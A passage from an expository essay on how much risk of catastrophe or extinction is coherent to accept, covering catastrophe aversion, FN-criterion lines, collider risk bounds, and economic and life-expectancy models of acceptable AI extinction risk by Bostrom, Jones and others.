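and d is less than 2. A shared coin has an average badness of d/2. If she is averse to catastrophes, she would rather lose one worker for certain than toss that coin, so

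1 < d/2

and d is more than 2. She can't have both preferences.

The proof assumes that the official cares only about how many people die. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, objects that people may also care how the odds are generated, and may dislike one toss for a whole group more than separate tosses for each member. She finds this easier to defend than valuing lives more because they are lost together, but says that it violates expected utility theory. It needn't do so if the official treats the way the risk was imposed as part of the outcome, as Stefánsson and Bradley's theory would let her. Suppose one death counts as 1, two deaths count as 2.5, and the unfairness of naming a victim adds 0.2. The expected badness is then 1.2 for naming a victim, 1.125 for separate coins and 1.25 for a shared coin. The official can consistently prefer separate coins to naming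 a victim because they are fairer, and to a shared coin because she is averse to catastrophe.

It isn't clear how many people are averse to catastrophes. A technical note from 1982, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, reported that most of the people surveyed were. But Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies from several fields and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

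Keeney's conflict largely disappears for extinction. A 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies gives each person the same chance of death, and everyone meets the same fate whether or not it happens. Fairness is therefore no reason to mind this risk more than scattered deaths, and the case for special caution has to rest on other grounds.

### Limits that tighten with the number killed

Regulators who want to be stricter about large accidents often use an FN-criterion line. For each number N, the line sets the highest frequency, F, at which accidents may kill N or more people. For example, a line might allow accidents that kill at least 10 people no more than once every 10 years on average, and accidents that kill at least 100 no more than once every 100 years. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that such lines lead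 to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions.

*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with two plants. One has an accident that kills 10 people 0.1 times a year, and the other has an accident that kills 100 people 0.01 times a year. Each plant is exactly at the limit. Now suppose that one company buys both plants and changes nothing about them. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year that kill at least 10 people. If the regulator doubles the limits because there are two plants, the company is at only 55% of the new limit of 0.2, and it could increase the frequency of every accident by 80% and still pass. If the regulator keeps the original limits, the company fails, because 0.11 is more than 0.1.

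The inconsistency arises because the regulator looks only at the point where a plant comes closest to the line. A plant that sits exactly on the line for every number of deaths up to 1,000 kills about 7.5 people a year on average. The plant with the ten-death accident kills one a year on average, yet the regulator rates the two as equally tolerable.

Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule of minimizing expected disutility. A regulator would assign a badness to each size of accident, multiply it by the accident's frequency, and add up the results. The total for two plants would then be the sum of their separate totals, whoever owns them. The regulator could still count 100 deaths as more than ten times as bad as 10, so someone can be averse to catastrophes without using the line, which is where the fault lies.

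### Three in a million

The best-known limit on acceptable extinction risk dates from the Manhattan Project, when some scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, who had led one of the project's laboratories, told her he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower.

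Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, denied that any such probability existed. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes him in 1976: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." When the physicist Adrian Kent asked him about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up. A Los Alamos report on ignition, by the physicist Emil Konopinski and two colleagues, partly supports Bethe, because it contains no estimate of the probability. Konopinski and his colleagues argued from established physics that a runaway reaction was unreasonable to expect, but they conceded that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than their analysis allowed.

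Compton never corrected Buck's account, so he probably regarded three in a million as the highest risk he could accept, even if nobody had calculated the actual risk. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths. For any one person, though, it is roughly the chance of death that the woman with 40 years to live would accept for a pleasant walk in the hills. Whether Compton was reckless or cautious seems to depend on whether one multiplies the risk by the population.

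### Kent's argument about colliders

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. He was responding to a debate about a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. Some people feared that it might create strangelets, a hypothetical kind of matter that could, in the worst case, turn the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to dismiss this, and they also looked for collisions of the same kind in nature. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, so the risk can't be very large.

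Another group of physicists used the observed rate of supernovae in the same way. They concluded that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and called this bound safe and stringent. Kent replies that, with 6 billion people alive, the bound guarantees only that the expected number of deaths is below 120. He doubts that any government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and he assumes that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of the same expected number of deaths. He acknowledges that the true risk could be zero, because the physicists calculated an upper bound, not an estimate. He asks whether that bound would be reassuring enough without the theory.

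To find a bound that would be, he starts from British standards for storing radioactive waste:

1. It is unacceptable to impose a risk of more than 1 in a million a year of killing about five people.
2. Killing everyone is at least as bad, in proportion to the number of deaths, as killing five.
3. Six billion is about a billion times five.
4. So the yearly risk of killing everyone must be at least a billion times smaller, or below about 10⁻¹⁵, which is 1 in a million billion.

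This leaves out people who would otherwise have lived later. If 10 billion people at a time, each living 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years, extinction would mean 10¹⁷ fewer lives. That is about 10 million times today's population, and counting those lives lowers Kent's bound to 10⁻²² a year.

The weak point in Kent's argument is the step from a ceiling for waste sites to a ceiling for colliders. Under the waste standards, as Kent describes them, the absolute limit was 1 in 100,000 a year, and operators had to keep reducing risks until they were below 1 in a million. Kent starts from the second figure, which was a limit for natural events that could cause severe harm but was otherwise the level at which regulators stopped asking for improvements. Like other safety limits, that level depends on how much it costs operators to reduce the risk, and the cost may be quite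 different for a collider.

At the commuter's rate of $10 for each one-in-a-million chance of death, a risk at the physicists' bound of 2 in 100 million comes to 20 cents per person, or $1.2 billion for 6 billion people. This supports Kent's complaint that the bound alone doesn't make the risk negligible. But a risk at his stricter bound of 10⁻¹⁵ a year comes to only $60 a year for the whole world. Any real benefit from a collider would be worth that, so his bound looks excessive if we count only people alive today. The result depends almost entirely on whether we also count the 10¹⁷ future lives, because at the same rate they raise the figure for the physicists' bound to more than a hundred times what the world produces in a year.

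Kent accepts part of this criticism. He grants that comparing costs with benefits might justify a looser bound, and that a collider could lead to a discovery that saves many future lives. But he says its defenders should then argue that the benefits justify the risk, rather than claim, as they had, that the risk was negligible.

He is less sympathetic to what some of those involved called the asteroid test. A 10-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might wipe out humanity, so under this test an artificial risk below about 1 in a billion a year is acceptable. This is Hansson's sheer size fallacy applied to the whole species, because the asteroid risk is the same whether or not a collider runs. Kent compares the test to an industry that kills 10,000 unwilling people a year and defends itself by saying that far more die of natural causes.

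### When a risk is too small to think about

The philosopher Huw Price suggests in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was writing about people who dismiss the risk that AI could cause extinction, but the rule applies to any hazard.

Expected utility theory implies that the more damage an accident would do, the lower the probability at which a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose that a $1 million study would halve a plant's chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of damage. The study is worth its cost if that chance is above 1 in 500. If the accident would do $1 trillion of damage, the threshold falls to 1 in 500,000.

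Ignoring a risk is different from accepting it. Someone who commissions the study may learn that nothing more can be done, and then reasonably go ahead. Price also suggests what he calls a very crude upper bound on the risk. AI that threatens the species should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. By his own rule, it should be far safer. If a serious air accident kills 150 people, lowering the acceptable risk in proportion to the deaths gives about 2 in a million billion for a population of 8 billion, close to Kent's figure. Like Kent's bound, this assumes that the benefits stay the same while the deaths are multiplied by tens of millions.

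### Future people, survivors and repeated risks

Scaling by the number of deaths can go wrong even if the benefits stay the same, partly because extinction also prevents future generations from existing. Kent asks whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, if the planet stayed habitable. The immediate deaths are nearly equal, so anyone who answers yes must care a great deal about the people who would come later. Kent does, but he admits that it is hard to say who bears the loss, since people who never exist aren't there to be deprived. The number of future people is also uncertain. AI Impacts cites estimates from 10¹³ to 10⁵⁴, which make Compton's three-in-a-million risk equivalent to anything from 30 million to 3 × 10⁴⁸ deaths. Someone who gives future people no weight may be making a serious moral mistake, but her preferences can still be coherent.

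After an ordinary accident, a plant's owners can compensate victims or their families, and regulators can tighten the rules. Extinction would also rule out both of these responses. Any compensation must therefore come beforehand, for example as cheaper electricity or better medicine, and everyone must get some of it because everyone bears the risk. Starr's assumption that society finds the right level of safety by trial and error can't hold if the first error kills everyone. Regulators have to rely on theory instead, or on natural experiments such as the Moon.

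Finally, risks of extinction accumulate. If humanity takes a risk p on n separate occasions, it survives them all with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

so a 1% risk taken 69 times leaves about an even chance of survival. Suppose instead that 69 factories each have a 1% chance of killing a different group of 100 people. They kill 69 people on average, and society goes on. A ceiling for each project may be enough for the factories, but for extinction someone also has to watch the total. The physicists who calculated the collider's bound missed this when they wrote that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and with a risk of 2 in 100 million in each, the Earth's chance of surviving them all is only 37%.

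Taking many such risks isn't always a mistake. By the formula for an individual's ceiling, a 1% risk is worth taking for a benefit of just over 1/99 of everything at stake. If humanity takes 69 of these risks, each for that benefit, and the gains compound, it has an even chance of extinction and an even chance of ending up twice as well off. Anyone who would refuse that as a single gamble should refuse at least some of the 69 risks. The danger is that nobody considers the whole series, especially if 69 governments each take one risk and stay within a 1% ceiling.

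### Averting some catastrophes and not others

Expected utility theory also limits how much anyone should give up for protection. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, show that the largest share of utility worth sacrificing to prevent a catastrophe is proportional to the catastrophe's probability. If the chance of losing everything is one in a million, that share is one millionth.

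When there are several possible catastrophes, the right amount to spend on averting one depends on the others. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) illustrates this with two disasters that will each halve the world's consumption at a future date. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. Consumption, C, starts at 1, and its utility at each date is −1/C, so losing a given amount hurts more the poorer people are.

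| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because people would give up to 40% of their consumption to avert either disaster, and averting it costs only 35%. But once they have paid for one, they are poorer and have less to fear from the future, so they would give up at most 33% of what remains to avert the other. They should avert only one, and it doesn't matter which.

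Dealing with the worst catastrophe first can also be a mistake. In another of their examples, averting one catastrophe costs a third of consumption and brings a benefit worth half of consumption, while averting either of two others costs a fifth and brings a benefit worth three-eighths. If the government could avert only one, it should choose the first. Averting all three would be better than that, but the best plan is to avert only the two cheaper ones. A government facing many small catastrophes may also do best to avert only some of them. If averting each one costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, then with the utility function in the table it should avert about 17, however many are left.

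A government that pays to remove one danger and tolerates another just as likely and just as bad may therefore have coherent preferences, even if both would cost the same to remove. This is true only when the costs are a large part of what people have, so it doesn't apply to the official with the trains and buses, whose budget is tiny compared with the whole economy. It also depends on the shape of the utility function. Martin and Pindyck find that each catastrophe can be judged separately if utility is the logarithm of consumption.

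People survive the losses of consumption considered so far. Suppose instead that two independent dangers each have an even chance of killing everyone. Averting one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and averting the second raises it to 100%, so the second project adds twice as much as the first. If each still costs 35% of consumption, and the value of being alive is proportional to consumption, then averting neither is worth 0.25, averting one 0.325 and averting both about 0.42, so people should now avert both. But if the value of being alive is 3 − 1/C, where C is consumption, poverty hurts more. The figures are then 0.50, 0.73 and 0.63, and people should again avert only one.

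## How much AI risk life-expectancy and growth models accept

Coherence norms don't fix the value of a longer life, a larger income or the existence of future people, so models that all satisfy them can give very different maximum acceptable risks for the same hazard. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates that launching superintelligence (AI that would far surpass people at nearly every mental task) would raise the life expectancy of people now alive even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone. Economists who treat the main benefit of superintelligence as extra income can arrive at a maximum of a few per cent, or of zero.

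### Surgery or roulette

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette, to which some writers compare it. People who decline such surgery aren't safe, and about 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence. A patient who survives the operation may also gain many years, whereas a roulette player who survives is no better off for having played.

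His first model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He puts average remaining life without it at 40 years, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that new medicine would keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

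(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

and so when p is below 97.1%. This is the patient's ceiling from earlier, b/(L + b), with L = 40 and b = 1,360.

If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the ceiling would be 20/60, or 33.3%. Bostrom also considers what happens if life after the launch is better as well as longer. If each year were twice as good, the two ceilings would be 98.6% and 66.7%.

The average person in the model would accept a risk as high as 97% because she stands to gain 1,360 years of life beyond the 40 she has left. The surgery comparison explains less of this figure than it seems to, because a heart patient with months to live has much less to lose than she does.

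She may doubt that superintelligence would bring such medicine. If a successful launch had a one in ten chance of giving her 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, her life expectancy after it would be 176 years and her ceiling would be 77%. With a one in a hundred chance, her ceiling would be 25%. Her ceiling therefore stays high even if she has considerable doubt, provided that she values her thousandth year as much as her next one.

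Other medicine might also extend her life that much before superintelligence does. If she had an even chance of reaching 1,400 years without superintelligence, she could expect 720 years by declining it, and the highest risk she would accept would fall to 49%. Bostrom grants that effective anti-aging treatments could justify a much later launch, and he models a sharp fall in death rates before it. But he doesn't estimate how likely that is, and his first model assumes it won't happen.

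### Waiting for a safer launch

People could also launch superintelligence later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's second model, research reduces the risk at a constant proportional rate of r per year, while people go on dying at the current rate of m₀ = 1/40 per year. After a successful launch, the death rate falls to m₁ = 1/1,400 per year.

Waiting a year lowers the chance of catastrophe by about rp. It also exposes each person to a chance m₀ of dying first, which costs her the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is m₀(1 − p). The year she lives through while waiting is worth about 1/1,400 of the life she hopes for, which is m₁. Launching at once is therefore best only if

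rp ≤ m₀(1 − p) − m₁

and rearranging this gives the ceiling:

p ≤ (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the ceiling is 19%. The ceiling falls to 3.4% if research removes 50% a year and rises to 69% if it removes only 1%. These ceilings are lower than the 97% in the first model, even though the same length of life is at stake, because people now have a safer alternative, as with the better anaesthetic.

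When the risk starts above the ceiling, the best plan is to wait until it falls to the ceiling. If progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, the wait is about eight months from a starting risk of 20%, nine years from 50% and sixteen years from 99%. If progress cuts it by 50% a year, the wait is never more than five years. Very slow progress can also favour an early launch, because people would die waiting for a small improvement.

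The best launch date varies from person to person. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should launch at any risk below 48%, while someone who expects another 60 should wait until it is below 13%, even if they have the same beliefs and care equally about each year of life. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy that gives priority to the worst off would shorten the wait.

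A more detailed version separates the years before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. AGI here means AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have the finished system to study, hence his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and research removes 10% of the risk a year until then. That rate rises to 70% a year for the first few months after AGI arrives, falls to 25% for the next year, and then falls further. The best pause is about four months if the risk is 20% today, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

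He also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best launch date then depends on the results, and developers should launch sooner after good ones and wait longer after bad ones. Across his eight scenarios, the tests raise expected utility by 0.06% to 3.6%. He says the gains are small partly because he assumes infrequent and rather insensitive tests.

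### The value of the thousandth year

The calculations so far weight future and present years of life equally. If people instead discount future years by 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years now, and one of 1,400 years is worth about 33. By Bostrom's formulas, the highest acceptable risk when the choice is to launch AI now or never then falls from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is twice as good, it rises to 72%.

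He also considers people who value each extra year less than the one before, and takes utility to be the discounted years raised to the power 0.74, a figure based on studies in health economics. This lowers the 72% to 61%. If people can also wait, and research removes 10% of the risk each year, they should launch when the risk falls to about 21%, whether it started at 50% or at 99%. If research removes half the risk each year, they should wait until it falls to about 4%.

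Bostrom's figure of 0.74 may imply too much tolerance for risk. Someone with that utility function who didn't discount would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining years. Bostrom says that few people would take a coin toss between those outcomes, and many would probably refuse at 40% too. A risk function can also lower the highest acceptable risk without changing the value of any year. Under Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², that maximum falls from 97% to 83% in the first model.

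A more radical view is that people gain little from living past about seventy. Anyone who believes this has little reason to gamble on living 1,400 years, unless the years before seventy would also be much better. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows how much very sick people value the next year, but it is weak evidence about whether they would want a thousand more years.

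### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom calls this a kind of deniability clause. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, because policymakers may act on it before anyone sees one that includes future generations.

Including future people can reverse the conclusion. If humanity could last another billion years, launching a century later would use up one ten-millionth of that time, so the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 10 million. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

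There are many positions between caring only about existing people and caring equally about everyone who might ever live. Suppose a woman values humanity's having a future as much as F extra years of her own life, and expects that future to be safe if nobody launches superintelligence. Her ceiling in the first model is then

p < 1,360/(1,400 + F)

If F is 40, so that she cares as much about humanity's future as about the rest of her own life, her ceiling is still 94%, because the assumed benefit to her is so large. If F is 14,000, her ceiling falls to 9%.

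In reply to critics, Bostrom has said that he wouldn't defend the focus on existing people as the right view overall. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, and that it helps to work out the parts separately. He has also said that the 97% figure in his first model is only the risk above which launching no longer raises life expectancy under the model's assumptions. He denies that the model shows such a risk to be acceptable, since it leaves out much else that matters. The paper also says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

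This answers the charge that he recommends a 97% gamble, but it doesn't fully answer Haggstrom's worry about how other people will use the number.

### Operating on everyone

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient can consent to her own operation, but whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone else too. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

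Under Hansson's proposal, it would matter whether the launch was in each person's own interest. That depends on what that person wants, and Haggstrom doubts that most people want what the models assume. He suspects that most people, if asked, wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in order to live to 1,000. He has no survey to show this, but if he is right, launching superintelligence for their benefit would be paternalistic, because it would override their preferences to raise their life expectancy.

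Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that p could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch was certain to kill 97% of people at random and give the rest 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, the same as for a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. Most people would find the first launch monstrous, but it seems better than the second because the survivors could have children.

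Bostrom has replied that killing people by lottery may be worse than letting a technology develop, even if the expected results are the same. He adds that the lottery would leave some people with far longer lives than others, which matters to anyone who cares about equality of outcomes. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on considerations other than life expectancy. If those considerations can count against the lottery, then people's lack of consent can also count against the launch.

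### Growth instead of longer life

*The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2024 paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that Bostrom summarizes, models a utilitarian planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If the AI also reduces mortality, the planner accepts a much larger total risk.

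Some invented figures show why. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's, and suppose that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. This roughly fits a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million for someone who has 40 years left and spends $42,000 a year. Two utility functions that fit are

u(c) = 6 + ln(c)

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Under both utility functions, life today has a utility of 6, and a small raise adds the same amount of utility. As wealth grows, utility rises without limit under the first function but stays below 7 under the second.

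Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The planner can switch it off at any time, which ends the risk and keeps consumption where it is. She should run it for as long as

0.10 × c × u′(c) > 0.01 × u(c)

where u′(c) is the rate at which utility rises with consumption. With the first function, she runs it for 40 years. Consumption is then 55 times today's, and the total risk she has taken is 33%. With the second, she stops after four and a half years, having taken a total risk of 4.4%.

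The upper limit on utility also caps the one-time risk she would accept. With the second function, even unlimited wealth raises utility only from 6 to 7, so she would accept at most a 1 in 7 (14%) chance of death in exchange for it. If the AI also doubled everyone's remaining life, the maximum would be 57%, because the extra years would be worth as much as the years at risk. With the first function, she would accept a 50% risk for wealth alone only if people became about 400 times richer.

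Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. They ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth, and how much she would pay to avoid it. At what they consider a realistic level of risk aversion, she would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk. If she couldn't eliminate the risk, she might prefer not to develop the AI. They find that this result can reverse only if utility has no upper limit, and even then she would pay a remarkable amount for safety.

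Ordinary growth would also make people rich eventually, which helps explain why a planner might refuse unlimited wealth because of a small risk. Suppose that, without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and humanity would survive. AI then only makes people rich sooner. With the second utility function, a planner who discounts future utility by 1% a year would accept a risk of at most 4.8% for unlimited wealth now, and one who discounts it by 0.1% a year would accept at most 0.7%.

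Patience therefore lowers the maximum acceptable risk in this example, because a patient planner worries more about losing a long and prosperous future. But patience raises the maximum in Bostrom's first model, because a patient individual cares more about the centuries she might gain.

### What to pay for safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much spending to reduce the risk is justified, rather than how much risk is acceptable. US policymakers value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, Jones says spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the money reduces the risk. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified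 even if he gives no weight to future generations.

He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, to deal with a roughly 0.3% risk of death. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so he suggests a similar effort could be worthwhile.

But the pandemic supports a price below $10 million per death. At $10 million, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, or over 30% of GDP per head. If the 4% of GDP lost had bought complete protection, the country would have paid less than a seventh of that. At that lower rate, removing a 1% risk from AI would be worth about 13% of GDP in total, or 0.7% a year for twenty years. The country actually paid a higher rate, because the lost activity didn't remove the whole risk. COVID-19 also killed mainly older people, so counting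 years of life rather than deaths could justify a lower price.

The $100,000 figure is also weak because few people could pay more than a year's income to avoid a 1% risk. This high-payment effect makes Jones's lower figure of 1% of GDP a safer guide than the simple multiplication.

Some of Jones's other assumptions lead to much higher spending, according to *preventing the terminator scenario* in the investment newsletter klementoninvesting. The newsletter reports 5.9% of GDP a year if safety measures remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

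In Bostrom's first model, each percentage-point reduction in the risk adds 14 years to life expectancy. Someone who would accept a 90% risk if she had no better option should therefore still give up a great deal to reduce it.

### The assumptions compared

The table gives the highest risk each set of assumptions allows, or the spending it supports. The worked examples are the ones above that use invented figures.

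| Model | Main assumptions | Ceiling or spending |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, now or never | Success gives 1,400 years | 97% |
| Bostrom, now or never | Success gives 60 years | 33% |
| Bostrom, now or never | 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 44% |
| Bostrom, now or never | As above, but life is twice as good and extra years count for less | 61% |
| Bostrom, with waiting | 1,400 years, research removes 10% of the risk a year | 19% |
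| Bostrom, with waiting | 1,400 years, research removes 50% of the risk a year | 3.4% |
| Growth, worked example | Utility without a limit, 1% risk a year | 33% over 40 years |
| Growth, worked example | Utility with a limit, 1% risk a year | 4.4% over 4.5 years |
| Growth, worked example | Unlimited wealth at once, utility with a limit, 2% growth without AI | 4.8% |
| Growiec and Prettner | Realistic risk aversion, a risk that nobody can remove | Possibly zero |
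| Jones, simple estimate | $10 million per life, 1% risk over two decades | 5% of GDP a year |
| Jones, full model | No weight on future generations | At least 1% of GDP a year in most cases |

The biggest source of difference between the high and low ceilings on acceptable risk is the assumed value of success. A successful launch makes life 35 times as valuable as it is now in Bostrom's first model, but at most one-sixth more valuable in the growth example with a limit on utility. Coherence norms don't settle whether AI would extend life by centuries, which is a question of fact, or how much those centuries would be worth, which is a question of values.

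When people can wait, the speed of safety research can affect the highest acceptable risk even more than the assumed lifespan does. In Bostrom's second model, the option to wait multiplies the now-or-never ceiling on risk by m₀/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the current death rate and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Cutting the assumed lifespan from 1,400 years to 60 divides the ceiling by about three, while research that removes half the risk each year divides the ceiling by nearly thirty.

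## Charges of inconsistency about AI risk

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has repeatedly put the chance that AI dooms humanity, or that things otherwise go very badly, at 25%. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, notes that Amodei once said 10%, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI once put the risk of extinction at about 2%. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, reports that Sundar Pichai of Google has said 10% and Elon Musk 20%. All four run companies that develop AI, and critics accuse such people of accepting a risk that nobody would accept from any other technology. Others make the opposite accusation, that people who fear AI put up with pandemics, wars and car crashes.

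### Reactors

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, compares it with nuclear power. He told a meeting in New Delhi that European reactors must keep their risk of failure below 1 in 10 million a year, as Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports. AI companies publicly admit to a 10 to 20% risk of extinction, he said, and some of their engineers privately put it at 60 or 70%. His argument can be set out like this:

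1. Regulators refuse a reactor with more than a 1 in 10 million chance of failure a year.
2. Extinction is far worse than a reactor accident.
3. AI developers put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more.
4. So nobody who supports the limit for reactors should accept the risk from AI.

Russell said that the industry was off by a factor of 10 to 50 million. These figures give a smaller factor, since 10% is a million times the reactor limit and 70% is 7 million times. He may have had a stricter limit in mind. He told Whitworth that an acceptable chance of extinction would be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, and a risk of 10 to 50% is 10 to 50 million times 1 in 100 million. The reactor limit also covers one year, while the developers' figures cover a decade or more. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, which is still 100,000 times the reactor limit,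 so the argument holds.

The charge holds only if the probability ceiling for AI is no higher than the one for reactors, but ceilings depend on benefits. By the formula for an individual's ceiling, a 10% chance of death is worth taking only for a benefit greater than a ninth of everything at stake, and a 25% chance only for more than a third. A reactor's electricity could come from another source. Amodei has written that AI could double the human lifespan to 150 years, which would give someone with 40 years left another 75 and set her ceiling at 65%. He can therefore support strict limits on reactors while accepting a higher risk from AI without contradicting himself, but only if there is no safer way to get the same benefit, such as waiting for more safety research.

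The charge also applies only if one person or body holds both attitudes. AI developers don't license reactors, but governments do, and Russell complained in New Delhi that governments hear a figure of 25% and tell the companies to go ahead. A government that believed the figure would be open to the charge, but one that doesn't believe it may be wrong about AI without being inconsistent. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell says that President Trump considers the whole story about AI risk a hoax. The US government hasn't approved everything, either. Gilman reports in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model three days after its release because of what it could do in cyberattacks, then lifted the restrictions a few weeks later.

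A better version of the charge is that AI companies, unlike companies in some other industries, mostly don't have to prove their products safe. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly decide what risk is acceptable by weighing it against the benefits, and companies must show that their products meet the standard. AI companies mostly govern themselves. Russell told NDTV that AI systems should have to meet safety conditions before release, as planes and medicines do. This version of the charge doesn't depend on the figure of 1 in 10 million. A government that demands proof of safety from drug companies but not from AI companies should be able to justify the difference. Large benefits don't justify it, because a new drug may have them too. The government could reply that nobody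 yet knows how to prove an AI system safe, but regulators would normally refuse a drug for that reason.

### A plane with a 10% chance of crashing

The forum post *Video Link* transcribes a television interview in which the technology critic Aza Raskin asked the presenter Lester Holt to imagine boarding a plane. Half of the engineers who built the plane say it has a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone. Holt said he would rather stay at the gate. The argument is that people who would refuse this plane should also refuse AI.

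The half comes from a survey in which, according to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, 48% of 738 people who attended two academic conferences in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They were guessing about technology that nobody had built, whereas the engineers in the story had presumably inspected a finished machine. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* objects that few of the people invited replied, and that 20% of those who did gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance.

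Even if the 10% is right, the conclusion follows only if the maximum acceptable risk is the same for AI and the flight. A passenger with 40 years left should refuse a 10% risk of death unless the flight is worth more than 4.4 years of life to her, and hardly any flight is. But if she is escaping a besieged city where she has a 30% chance of being killed if she stays, she should board. Someone who thinks AI is worth the risk has to argue that humanity would also be in serious danger without it.

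Smith describes how a selfish person might see the risk from AI. Without AI, she will certainly die within a few decades. With it, she has a 25% chance of dying within a decade and a 25% chance of living for as long as she likes. If she has 40 years left and would die after ten in the bad case, that risk takes an average of 7.5 years off her life, so the gamble is worth taking if the good case adds more than 30 years. Many people might accept that gamble for themselves.

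They would also be taking the risk for everyone else. The plane comparison makes AI look better than it is, because Holt could choose not to board, while nobody could opt out of an AI system that kills everyone. In the version Russell told Whitworth, the whole world boards a plane that takes off and never lands. The philosopher Carissa Véliz says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that the people who carry most of the risk are not those making the decisions. She compares the executives to bankers before the 2008 crash, and suspects that some of them overrate the protection their money and bunkers would give them.

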